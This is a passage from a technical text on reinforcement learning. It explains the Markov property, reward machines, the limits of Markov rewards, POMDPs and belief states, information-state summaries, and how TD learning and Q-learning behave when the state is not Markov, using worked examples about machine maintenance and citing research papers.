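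Gimbert proves that an agent needs no memory to act optimally if the payoff has two properties. The first is that deleting any finite beginning of a sequence of rewards leaves its payoff unchanged. The second, called submixing, is that interleaving two sequences never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two. The long-run average has both properties, and it is submixing because the average of an interleaved sequence is a weighted average of the averages of its parts. Submixing makes memory unnecessary because an agent that alternates between two actions in the same state is interleaving two sequences, and it could do as well by always choosing one of them.

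A patrol robot must visit each of two rooms infinitely often. This goal is not submixing, because visiting only the left room or only the right room fails, but interleaving the two succeeds. A deterministic stationary policy fails because it always turns the same way from the corridor between the rooms. The robot can succeed by remembering which room it visited last, or by tossing a coin each time it is in the corridor, which brings it to both rooms infinitely often with probability 1.

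Gimbert also states that applying an increasing function, such as a threshold, to any goal that needs no memory gives another such goal. This is true of goals with the two properties above, but the coin game shows that it is false for total reward. Maximizing the chance that the total reaches 2 needs memory, even though maximizing the total does not.

### Rewards that depend on the past

In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action, but many tasks reward a sequence of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid world in which a robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The robot's position and action are enough to predict its next position. But the reward for entering the office is 1 if the robot has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, so the position lacks the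 Markov property, which covers rewards as well as next states.

The remedy is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the task and outputs the rewards. It changes state when certain events occur, such as the agent reaching the coffee machine. For this task, the reward machine needs only two states besides "finished".

| State of the reward machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
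|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | robot reaches the coffee machine | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | robot steps on a decoration | finished | 0 |
| has coffee | robot reaches the office | finished | 1 |
| has coffee | robot steps on a decoration | finished | 0 |

Any other event leaves the reward machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. The pair (position, state of the reward machine) has the Markov property because the next position depends only on the current position and the action, and the reward machine's next state and reward depend only on its current state and the event that just occurred. The theorem therefore applies to these pairs. The grid has 12 × 9 = 108 squares, so there are at most 216 pairs before the task ends, however long the history gets.

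The bonus for every third run since the last service, which broke the Markov property for the gauge, needs a reward machine with three states. The states record whether zero, one or two runs have occurred since the last bonus or service.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, which limits how much history it can track. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it cannot count without an upper limit. For example, it cannot determine whether a robot has visited one room exactly as many times as another if the number of visits is unlimited. Ordinary reward machines also give only fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random rewards.

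In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) remove the limit on counting by writing tasks in a language that was designed for checking running programs and can store values in variables. In one example, a robot that has moved north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. An earlier system used the same language but hid the monitor's state from the agent, so the same action in the same place could earn different rewards for reasons the agent couldn't see. When Donnelly and colleagues showed agents the monitor's state, the agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively. The drawback is that the monitor may have infinitely many states.

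All these methods assume that the agent can tell when an event has occurred. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. If a camera may mistake a vase for a coffee machine, the agent cannot be sure which state the reward machine is in, so the method keeps a probability for each state. It also learns the reward machine from noisy records. It did about as well as methods with a hand-written reward machine, and better than neural networks that had to learn what to remember.

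### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Sometimes no Markov reward, meaning one based only on the current state and action, will make an agent do the task its designer has in mind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if, from the starting state, those policies have the highest expected return and every other deterministic stationary policy has less. They prove that for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

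Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward on positions works. If the robot's moves always succeed, one reason is that a policy that moves north from the starting square, and behaves differently only in squares it never reaches, gets the same return as "always north", so the reward cannot make one acceptable and the other not.

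Another obstacle remains even when the agent visits every state. Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The task is to use one button on the left and the other on the right. Let x₁ and x₂ be the discounted totals from always pressing button 1 or button 2 on the left, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same for the right. If both acceptable policies have the highest return V, then

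x₁ + y₂ = V and x₂ + y₁ = V.

Adding these gives (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂) = 2V. Each bracket is the return from pressing the same button in both rooms. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and the forbidden policies are also optimal under this reward.

A reward function can express both tasks if the state includes some of the history. If the state includes the robot's last direction, a penalty of 1 for every change of direction expresses the first task. If it includes the last button pressed, a penalty for pressing the same button again expresses the second.

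Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state and action, with discounting, then solves linear inequalities that rank the acceptable policies above those that differ from one of them in a single action. In small random environments, some tasks were inexpressible under almost every setting, and more tasks were inexpressible when the acceptable policies had less in common. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task, which is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward can make either action best or both equally good, and there are no other tasks of this kind.

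Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when a Markov reward is enough. The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories, and require them to satisfy four standard axioms from the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

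- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee a number u(h) for every history h such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. A reward then always exists, because the designer can pay the increase in u at each step, but that reward may depend on the whole history. A fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, removes the dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The result is

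u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

which has the same form as the identity for the return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The factor γ(t) can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it. In the two rooms, the agent should prefer button 2 on the right after pressing button 1 on the left, and button 1 after pressing button 2, so the task violates the fifth axiom. The coin game satisfies the other four axioms but violates the fifth in the same way. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies with the same outcomes are equally good, so on their account a preference between policies that differ only on squares the robot never reaches is not a goal.

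The theorem therefore gives the reward hypothesis a precise condition, but it doesn't establish whether people's goals meet it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three classes of goals that often do not: those that combine several objectives, those that involve risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

### Constraints and coin tosses

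Suppose the operator may service the machine in at most one step in ten, on average over a long period. "Service when worn" earns 8.33 per step but services the machine in one step in six. "Always run" meets the limit but earns only 2.5.

The operator can do better by tossing a coin whenever the gauge reads "worn" and servicing the machine only on heads. The machine is then good 75% of the time, worn 20% and stopped 5%, so the operator services it in exactly one step in ten. This earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 6 per step, the most that the limit allows. Because the limit applies to averages, matching single-step probabilities still works, and the operator doesn't need the log. An operator without a coin could also earn 6 by servicing the machine every second time the gauge reads "worn", but would have to remember what happened the last time.

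Charging a price for each service cannot replace the limit. If a service costs less than 35, "service when worn" is the best policy, and if it costs more, "always run" is. At exactly 35, both policies and every mixture of them earn 2.5 per step after paying for services, so the operator has no reward-based reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate independence and continuity, and the machine example violates independence. "Always run" is better than "service when worn", because the second breaks the limit. If each policy is mixed with "always run" by a single coin toss at the start, the first mixture still earns 2.5. On average, the second earns about 5.4 and services the machine in one step in twelve, which is within the limit, so the second is now better.

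### Unknown dynamics

A slot machine with one arm pays 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers both equally likely. As with the two coins at the start, the agent expects 0.5 from the first pull, then 0.82 from the second if the first succeeded or 0.18 if it failed. There is only one state, so it cannot record the results of earlier pulls.

Suppose a second arm always pays 0.6. With one pull left, the second arm is better, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. With two pulls, always choosing the second arm earns 1.2. Trying the unknown arm first, and staying with it only after a success, earns

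0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21.

With three pulls, the best plan earns about 1.93, while pulling the second arm every time earns 1.8. Every rule that ignores the record earns at most 0.6 per pull. The best plan does better because its first pull, which earns 0.1 less on average than the second arm would, gives information that improves the later choices.

The agent only needs to track the number of successes minus the number of failures, because each success multiplies the odds that the arm is the good one by 9 and each failure divides them by 9.

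| Successes minus failures | Probability that the arm is the good one | Chance that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |

A Bayes-adaptive MDP applies this idea to any MDP with unknown dynamics. Let θ stand for one possible dynamics function, p_θ, and let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives it. The state of the new process is the pair (s, b). The probability of the next state and reward is the average over the possibilities,

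p(s', r | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) p_θ(s', r | s, a),

and after the agent sees s' and r, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

b'(θ) = b(θ) p_θ(s', r | s, a) / p(s', r | s, b, a).

Both formulas use only the current pair, the action and the outcome, so the pair is a Markov state with known dynamics, and the theorem applies again. An optimal policy for the pairs has the highest expected return, averaged over the agent's initial beliefs, and it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under those beliefs.

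Suppose the operator with a gauge doesn't know whether a worn machine stops on one run in two, as before, or on only one in fifty. If it stops on one in fifty, the best policy is to run the machine in both working conditions, which has an expected return of about 93.5 from a good start, compared with 84.7 for servicing it when it is worn. To learn which case is true, the operator needs a count of how many runs of a worn machine ended in a stoppage, which the gauge does not show. An operator who always services a worn machine never gets this evidence. Running it once provides some, but lowers the expected return by about 20 if the chance of a stoppage is one in two, so whether to try it depends on the operator's initial beliefs and the discount factor.

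The number of possible beliefs usually grows with every step, which makes exact planning impractical for most problems. Q-learning avoids beliefs, but its table of values also summarizes the past and changes as the agent learns. The policy it is meant to find can be stationary, even though the agent's behaviour during learning depends on the history.

The arm's true probability is hidden and fixed. Beliefs can also serve as a state when a hidden quantity, such as the wear on a machine without a gauge, changes over time.

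## Making a Markov state out of observations that are not Markov

The complete history is a Markov state in every environment, so the operator without a gauge already has one in the logbook. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, build an MDP in which each possible log is a state. Each action adds one entry to the log, and the environment determines how likely each entry is. Backward induction works on logs as it did on gauge readings, and no policy does better than the one it finds.

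This MDP is too large to be useful, because the number of possible logs grows exponentially with the number of steps and no log ever recurs. The operator needs a summary of the log that is small enough to work with and keeps everything that matters for future income.

### The model with a hidden state

Most work on this problem assumes that a Markov state exists but the agent cannot see it. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP with hidden states, a set of observations, and a function q(o | s') that gives the probability of observation o when the hidden state is s'. For the machine, q(working | good), q(working | worn) and q(stopped | stopped) are all 1.

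Some authors also let the observation depend on the action. This is useful if the operator can inspect the machine, because inspecting it and running it would then give different observations of the same wear.

### Remembering the last few steps

The simplest summary is the most recent part of the log. A process is of order k if the last k action-observation pairs give the same forecast as the whole history, whatever the agent does next. Those k pairs are then a Markov state. The sliding puck is an example with k = 2, since its last two positions give its velocity. If the motor responds one step late, the last two pairs also include the push that has not yet taken effect.

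If the state is a window of the last k actions and observations, there are (number of actions × number of observations)ᵏ possible windows (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012, *Predictive State Representations*), so the number of states grows exponentially with k.

For the machine, no finite k is enough. Suppose the window shows k uneventful runs. If a service came just before them, the chance that the next run stops the machine is 0.144 for k = 2 and 0.181 for k = 4. If the machine had already been running for a long time, the chance is close to 0.2. The difference shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. The next section covers the statistical problem of choosing k from data when the true order is unknown.

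### The belief state

An agent that knows the dynamics function can instead keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, b, is the belief state. After action a, reward r and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') = q(o | s') Σₛ b(s) p(s', r | s, a) / P(o, r | b, a).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each next hidden state s', and q(o | s') weights it by how likely the observation o is in that state. The denominator is the numerator summed over all s', so the new probabilities add up to 1.

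For a working machine, one number is enough. Let b be the chance that it is worn. If the operator runs it and it keeps working, the new chance is

b' = [0.2(1 − b) + 0.5b] / (1 − 0.5b) = (0.2 + 0.3b) / (1 − 0.5b).

A service or repair resets b to 0. As long as the machine then keeps working, b takes the values in the earlier table: 0.2 after one run, 0.289 after two, and so on towards 0.4, which the formula leaves unchanged. The formula also leaves b = 1 unchanged, because a worn machine that keeps working is still worn.

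The update doesn't depend on the policy, because the policy's factors cancel, as they did in the test of the Markov property. They don't cancel in the log of the mechanic who could see the wear. After a service and one run, the formula gives a 0.2 chance that the machine is worn, but if the mechanic then decides to run it again, the machine is certainly good.

The belief is a Markov state. The current belief and the action determine the probability of each reward and observation, and the update then determines the next belief. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. Subramanian and colleagues note that researchers have known this since Åström's work in 1965.

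Beliefs vary continuously, so a planner cannot list them in a table, but it can represent their values with straight lines. Any fixed plan has one expected return if the machine is good and another if it is worn. Its return at belief b is the average of the two weighted by b, which is a straight line in b. With two steps left before the factory closes, running the machine now, and running it again if it still works, is worth 19 − 27b, while servicing it first is worth 9. The best value is the higher of these two lines, which cross at b = 10/27, or about 0.37. This is why the best action changed between the fourth and fifth uneventful run in the earlier calculation. With more steps there are more plans and more lines, but the best value at each belief is still that of the highest line. Exact algorithms for POMDPs rely on this.

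The drawbacks are that the agent must know the dynamics function and that the update sums over every hidden state. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exact calculation takes too much computation in practice, so reinforcement learning systems with neural networks learn their own summary of the history.

### What a summary has to predict

The belief can contain more than an agent needs. Subramanian and colleagues ask what a summary must do for planning to work, and find two conditions. Let z be the summary of history h. It is an information state if, for every history and action,

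E[Rₜ₊₁ | h, a] = r(z, a) and

P(Zₜ₊₁ = z' | h, a) = p(z' | z, a).

The summary z must predict the expected next reward and the next summary as well as the whole history does. The agent must also be able to tell from z which actions are available.

These conditions are enough for a Bellman equation. Let f_N(h) be the best expected return over the next N steps for an agent with history h, and define a function of the summary alone by g₀(z) = 0 and

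g_N(z) = maxₐ [ r(z, a) + γ Σ_z' p(z' | z, a) g_{N−1}(z') ].

The claim is that f_N(h) = g_N(z) for every history. With no steps left, both are 0. Suppose the claim holds for N − 1 steps. The complete history is a Markov state, so

f_N(h) = maxₐ E[ Rₜ₊₁ + γ f_{N−1}(Hₜ₊₁) | h, a ].

By assumption, we can replace f_{N−1}(Hₜ₊₁) with g_{N−1}(Zₜ₊₁). By the first condition, the expected reward is r(z, a). By the second, the expected value of what follows is the sum over z'. The result is g_N(z), so the claim also holds for N steps. A policy that chooses the best action from z is therefore as good as any policy that uses the whole log. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, letting N grow gives the same result for a process that never ends.

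This is less than the Markov property requires. The summary need not predict the reward and its own next value jointly, or predict the next observation at all. Suppose a television in the workshop shows a film while the operator works. The operator observes the film, and today's scene helps to predict tomorrow's, but an information state can leave the film out because it affects neither the machine nor the income.

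Some problems allow the state to be compressed much further. If a process and its rewards are both symmetric around zero, the distance from zero is enough. In problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the controller needs only its best estimate of the hidden state, which engineers compute with the Kalman filter.

### The machine with hidden wear, solved

For the operator without a gauge, the number of runs since the last service or repair and whether the machine has stopped together form an information state. Each action has a known reward. The count starts at 0 because the machine starts good, and a service or repair resets it to 0. A run either adds 1 to the count or stops the machine, and the count determines the probability of each.

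The remaining question is how many runs to allow before each service.

| Runs before each service | Expected return from a good machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 46.3 |
| never service | 40.1 |

The figure for two runs follows from the earlier result that two runs and then a service or repair have an expected return of 14.95. Either way, the machine is good again after the third step, so the return v satisfies v = 14.95 + 0.729v, which gives 55.2.

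Checking the Bellman equation confirms that no other use of the log does better. Servicing is worth 0.9 × 55.2, or about 49.6, at any count. Running again is worth 50.2 after one run, 48.2 after two, and even less at higher counts because the machine is more likely to stop. In terms of the belief, the optimal policy is to service the machine once the chance of wear exceeds about 0.22.

Servicing after every run and servicing after every second run both earn an average of exactly 5 per step over the long term. With discounting, the second schedule is better because it postpones the step without income. With a gauge the expected return is 84.7, so installing one at the start is worth up to 29.5 to this operator.

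A summary of the history can be enough to choose the best actions without being enough to predict what happens next. Here, a window of two steps is not a Markov state, but it is enough to carry out the best policy, which is to service a working machine if the last two actions were both runs.

Subramanian and colleagues describe a similar maintenance problem in which the operator can pay for an inspection. The condition found at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. Unlike a belief, both this pair and the count of runs can be computed without the wear probabilities, so a learner that does not know them can still use either one.

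Counts are less flexible than beliefs, however. If a worn machine earned 8 per run instead of 10, the belief update would use each run's income as evidence of whether the machine was worn before that run, but the count would not.

### Observations that arrive late

Income of this kind would act as a gauge that reads one step late. Delays are common in real equipment and simple to handle. If readings of a Markov state arrive d steps late, the last reading and the d actions taken since then form an information state. Because the underlying state is Markov, these determine the probabilities of the present state, and so the expected reward. Each new reading replaces the old one, and the oldest action drops off the list. With three states, two actions and a delay of ten steps, there are at most 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 information states.

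The summary must also include anything else that arrives on time. The operator with a late gauge still sees immediately whether the machine is working, so three cases remain when it is.

| What the operator knows | Chance that the machine is worn now | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| just serviced or repaired | 0 | run |
| last reading "good", run since | 0.2 | run |
| last reading "worn", run since | 1 | service |

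The best policy has an expected return of 57.8. A gauge without delay raises the return by 29.5, but a gauge that is one step late raises it by only 2.6. By the time the late gauge shows "worn", the operator has already run the worn machine once, and half the time it has stopped.

### Forecasts in place of hidden states

An agent that never observes wear cannot directly check its belief about it. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) propose building the state entirely from forecasts that the agent can check. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its forecast is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of forecasts is a predictive state if it determines the forecast for every other test.

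A working machine needs only one test, "run it and see it stop". Let c be its forecast. After a run that leaves the machine working, the new forecast is

c' = (0.1 + 0.3c) / (1 − c).

The denominator is the chance that the first run leaves the machine working. The numerator is the chance that the first run leaves it working and a second run then stops it. If c starts at 0 after a service, the formula gives 0.1, 0.144 and 0.168, the same stoppage probabilities as before.

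An operator who knew nothing about wear could find the constants from the log. Straight after a service, c is 0 and the second of the next two runs has a stoppage in 10% of cases, which gives the 0.1. One run after a service, c is 0.1 and the figure is 13%. Dividing the 0.03 increase by the 0.1 increase in c gives the 0.3.

Littman, Sutton and Singh's own example has five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, and a "reset" action returns it to the right-hand end. The agent sees a 1 only if it resets when the system is already there. The chance that a reset produces a 1 starts at 1 and falls with each pair of floats, to 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and eventually 0.2. As with the machine, no fixed-length window is enough, because the agent may have floated for longer than the window.

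They prove that a predictive state never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has hidden states, even if the formulas for combining forecasts must be linear. Singh, James and Rudary show, however, that some systems have a finite set of forecasts but no finite POMDP, because the weights in the forecasting formulas can be negative while the probabilities of moving between hidden states can't. Both papers are only about prediction. For control, the forecasts must also cover rewards, which can be done by treating the reward as part of the observation.

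### Acting on the observation alone

An agent may have no memory to spare. A memoryless operator who sees only "working" has two deterministic policies: always run, which returns 40.1, and always service, which returns 0. But servicing a working machine at random, with probability q each time, can do better than either. Its expected return from a good machine is

(1 − q)(3.25 + 6.75q) / (0.0811 + 0.0108q + 0.0081q²),

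which is highest, at 44.0, when q is about 0.21.

| Operator | Expected return from a good machine |
|---|---|
| memoryless, always runs | 40.1 |
| memoryless, services at random about one time in five | 44.0 |
| counts runs, services after two | 55.2 |
| sees the wear | 84.7 |

Randomising never helps an agent with a Markov state. In each state, the value of a mixture of two actions is a weighted average of their separate values, so it cannot beat the better one, and the agent can choose differently in every state. Randomising can help the memoryless operator, who has to use the same rule for good and worn machines, and whose choice of rule also changes how often a machine observed as "working" is worn. Tossing a coin at each step spreads services through the runs, as using the count would, but less regularly. A single toss before the first step, to decide between always running and always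 servicing, would only average the values of those two policies, 40.1 and 0.

The advantage of randomising can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two hidden states that look the same. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while B gives −1 and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, the roles of A and B are reversed. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state can get a return of 10. One that always takes the same action gets at best 1 followed by −1 forever, a return of −8. Choosing by coin toss at every step gives an expected return of 0. Alternating between A and B gives at least 8, because only the first action can be wrong. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant multiplies these gaps by the same constant.

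To alternate, the agent must know whether the step number is odd or even, which is a form of memory. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, prove that randomising adds nothing once the rule may change with time. If the rule is fixed at every step except one, the expected return is linear in the probability of servicing at that step, so one of 0 and 1 is at least as good as any probability between them. Repeating this for each step removes all the randomisation without lowering the return. The argument fails for a stationary policy because the same servicing probability q applies at every step, and the return is no longer linear in q.

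The machine's operator can do as well with a clock as with a logbook by following the fixed schedule run, run, service. A freshly serviced machine cannot stop on its first run, so any stoppage comes when the service is due. The repair then replaces the service, and the schedule stays on time. The expected return is 55.2.

### What hidden states cost in computation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) surveys methods that solve MDPs in polynomial time and proves that hiding the state makes planning much harder. Finding the best policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems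 have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which probably makes it easier than the general case but still intractable. The paper also shows that the agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, however much computation it does in advance.

No algorithm can exactly solve every POMDP with an infinite horizon. If rewards are discounted, a planner can still get arbitrarily close to the best return by planning over a long enough finite horizon, because later rewards add little to the return.

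Restricting the agent to memoryless policies reduces the difficulty without removing it.

| Policies allowed | Difficulty of deciding whether a given return is achievable |
|---|---|
| any, with a Markov state | polynomial time |
| any that use the history, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| any that use the history, no end | no algorithm solves every case |
| memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
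| memoryless, randomised | at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and solvable with polynomial memory |

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove the result in the last row. They also show that the randomised problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem whose exact difficulty had then been an open question for at least 35 years. The two problems are connected because the best probabilities can contain square roots. For example, the machine's best servicing rate is exactly (20√7 − 51) / 9.

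A policy with a few memory states is no easier to find than a memoryless one. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that it is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP whose state includes the memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an agent can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. No algorithm can decide this for every POMDP, but the question is NP-complete when the amount of memory is fixed.

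These results describe the worst case. Hiding the state made the machine problem only slightly harder, because only a few values of its information state matter. A designer who finds such a summary of the history can treat the problem as an MDP.

### Summaries that are only nearly sufficient

The number of runs has no upper limit, so an operator with a small notepad might stop counting at two and write "two or more". This summary satisfies the second condition only approximately, because the chance of a stoppage at "two or more" varies between 0.144 and 0.2.

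Subramanian and colleagues work out how much such errors can cost. Suppose the designer writes down a model of the summary, with an expected reward for each value of z and each action, and probabilities for the next value of z. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward for any history and action. Let δ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next values. Solve the Bellman equation for the model, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values in the solution. In the discounted version that Sinha and Mahajan give, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the best history-based policy by at most

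2(ε + γδD) / (1 − γ).

At each step, the model's reward is off by at most ε. Its discounted estimate of the next state's value is off by at most γδD, because moving a probability of δ from the best next value to the worst lowers the average by δD. The discounted sum of these errors over all steps is at most (ε + γδD) / (1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the model's value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by up to this amount.

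For the machine, ε is 0 because the operator knows what each action earns. Where the summary leaves a stoppage probability uncertain, the model in the table below uses the midpoint of the possible values.

| What the operator keeps | δ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| only "working" or "stopped" | 0.1 | 99 | 15.1 |
| count up to "two or more" | 0.028 | 27.8 | 0 |
| count up to "five or more" | 0.006 | 5.9 | 0 |
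| count up to "ten or more" | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bound assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, so it can be far too pessimistic. In the first row it is larger than the best possible return, 55.2, so it is uninformative there. But it shrinks by a factor of about 5/8 with each extra run the operator counts, so it gives a guarantee even to someone who has not worked out the best policy.

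The errors ε and δ measure how well a summary predicts rewards and its own next value, and a learner can estimate both from experience. Subramanian and colleagues train neural networks to summarise the history by reducing both errors.

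## What learning algorithms lose when the property fails, and how to detect it

An agent that learns from experience usually treats some summary of its history as the state. If the summary is not Markov, the harm depends on the learning method, because some methods rely on the Markov property at every update and others hardly use it.

### Learning from the next estimate or from the whole return

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and wants to estimate the value V(o) of each observation o. A Monte Carlo method waits for the episode to end, records the return that followed o, and averages many such returns. A temporal-difference method, or TD method, does not wait. After each step it replaces V(o) with

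(1 − α) V(o) + α [ r + γ V(o') ],

where r is the reward, o' is the next observation and α is the learning rate. The estimate V(o') stands in for all the rewards still to come. Q-learning does the same with the highest estimate among the next actions. Researchers call this updating of one estimate from another "bootstrapping".

V(o') is an average over every way of arriving at o'. If o' is a Markov state, the route doesn't affect what follows, so the average is the right value to use. Otherwise, the agent may have arrived by a route that leads to unusually good or bad rewards, and the average doesn't distinguish that route from the others.

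Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD with eight short episodes and no discounting. In one episode, the agent starts in state A, receives 0, moves to state B, receives 0 and stops. The other seven start in B and stop after one reward, which is 1 in six episodes and 0 in one. Both methods value B at 6/8 = 3/4. Monte Carlo values A at 0, because the only return that followed A was 0. TD, applied repeatedly to the eight episodes until its estimates settle, values A at 3/4, because A led to B without a reward and B is worth 3/4.

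If B is Markov, the seven episodes that began in B are evidence about what happens after A, and 3/4 is the better forecast. If the route to B matters, only one episode is relevant, and it ended in 0. We cannot tell from these data which is true, since a reward of 0 after B should happen one time in four even if B is Markov. Ten episodes that passed through A and all ended in 0 would be strong evidence that the route matters, because that would happen only about once in a million times if the chance of a 1 were really 3/4.

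When the machine has no gauge, more data does not remove the disagreement. Suppose the operator always runs the machine and estimates the values of "working" and "stopped" from a very long log, with γ = 0.9.

| Observation | TD estimate | Monte Carlo estimate |
|---|---|---|
| working | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| stopped | −21.5 | −13.9 |

A repair always leaves the machine good, and a good machine is worth 40.1 under this policy, so "stopped" is worth −50 + 0.9 × 40.1 = −13.9. TD replaces 40.1 with its value for "working", 31.6, which mixes good machines with worn ones, and gets −50 + 0.9 × 31.6 = −21.5. The Monte Carlo value for "working" also mixes good machines (40.1) with worn ones (6.8), but it is the correct average of the returns that follow the observation.

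TD methods remain popular because they learn at every step, while a Monte Carlo return includes the randomness of every later step, so its average can take a long time to settle. TD(λ) is a family of methods between the two. An n-step return is the sum of n actual rewards and the agent's value estimate for the observation it has reached. TD(λ) averages these returns with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so λ = 0 is the TD method above and λ = 1 is Monte Carlo. With a Markov state, every λ eventually leads to the same values.

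### What Q-learning converges to

Singh and colleagues worked out where Q-learning ends up if an agent uses its observations as states. They assume that a fixed policy gathers the data, choosing at random from the current observation and giving every action a positive probability. Q-learning then still converges with probability 1, and its limit is the solution of

Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₒ' P(o' | s, a) maxᵦ Q(o', b) ].

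Here P(s | o, a) is the long-run share of steps with observation o and action a on which the hidden state was s. The equation is the Bellman equation of an MDP whose states are the observations and whose probabilities are averages over the hidden states. These averages depend on the policy that gathered the data. With a Markov state there is nothing to average, so any data-gathering policy that keeps trying every action leads to the same limit.

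For the machine, suppose an operator services a working machine at random with some fixed probability and runs it otherwise.

| Share of working machines serviced while gathering data | Share of runs that end in a stoppage | Q-learning's value for running a working machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.133 | 35.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.059 | 69.8 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.010 | 94.5 |

The machine is the same in all three rows, but running looks safer the more often the operator services it. Running has the higher value in each case, so the policy from Q-learning is to always run the machine, which returns 40.1 when the machine starts in good condition. Servicing at random about one time in five would return 44.0, but Q-learning can't produce that policy because it picks a single action for each observation.

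Most agents gather data with a policy that changes as they learn, and their estimates may then never converge. Suppose a repair costs 100 instead of 50. Servicing now looks better than running if more than one run in nine ends in a stoppage. An agent that mostly runs the machine sees a stoppage in about one run in seven, so its estimates shift towards servicing. Once it mostly services the machine, nearly every run starts with the machine in good condition and hardly any end in a stoppage, so the estimates shift back towards running.

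The two actions tie if the agent services one working machine in six. An agent that settled there would lose about 0.85 per step, while one that always serviced would earn 0. According to Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Perkins and Pendrith proved in 2002 that a stable set of estimates exists if the agent's action probabilities vary continuously with the estimates, but that the resulting policy can be significantly worse than one that keeps switching.

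Hidden states can also rule out a single best memoryless policy. With a Markov state, one policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues construct a problem in which two observations lead to hidden states that look alike, and the same action gives a reward of 100 in one and −100 in the other. Making that action more likely raises the value of one starting observation and lowers the value of the other, so no memoryless policy is best for both.

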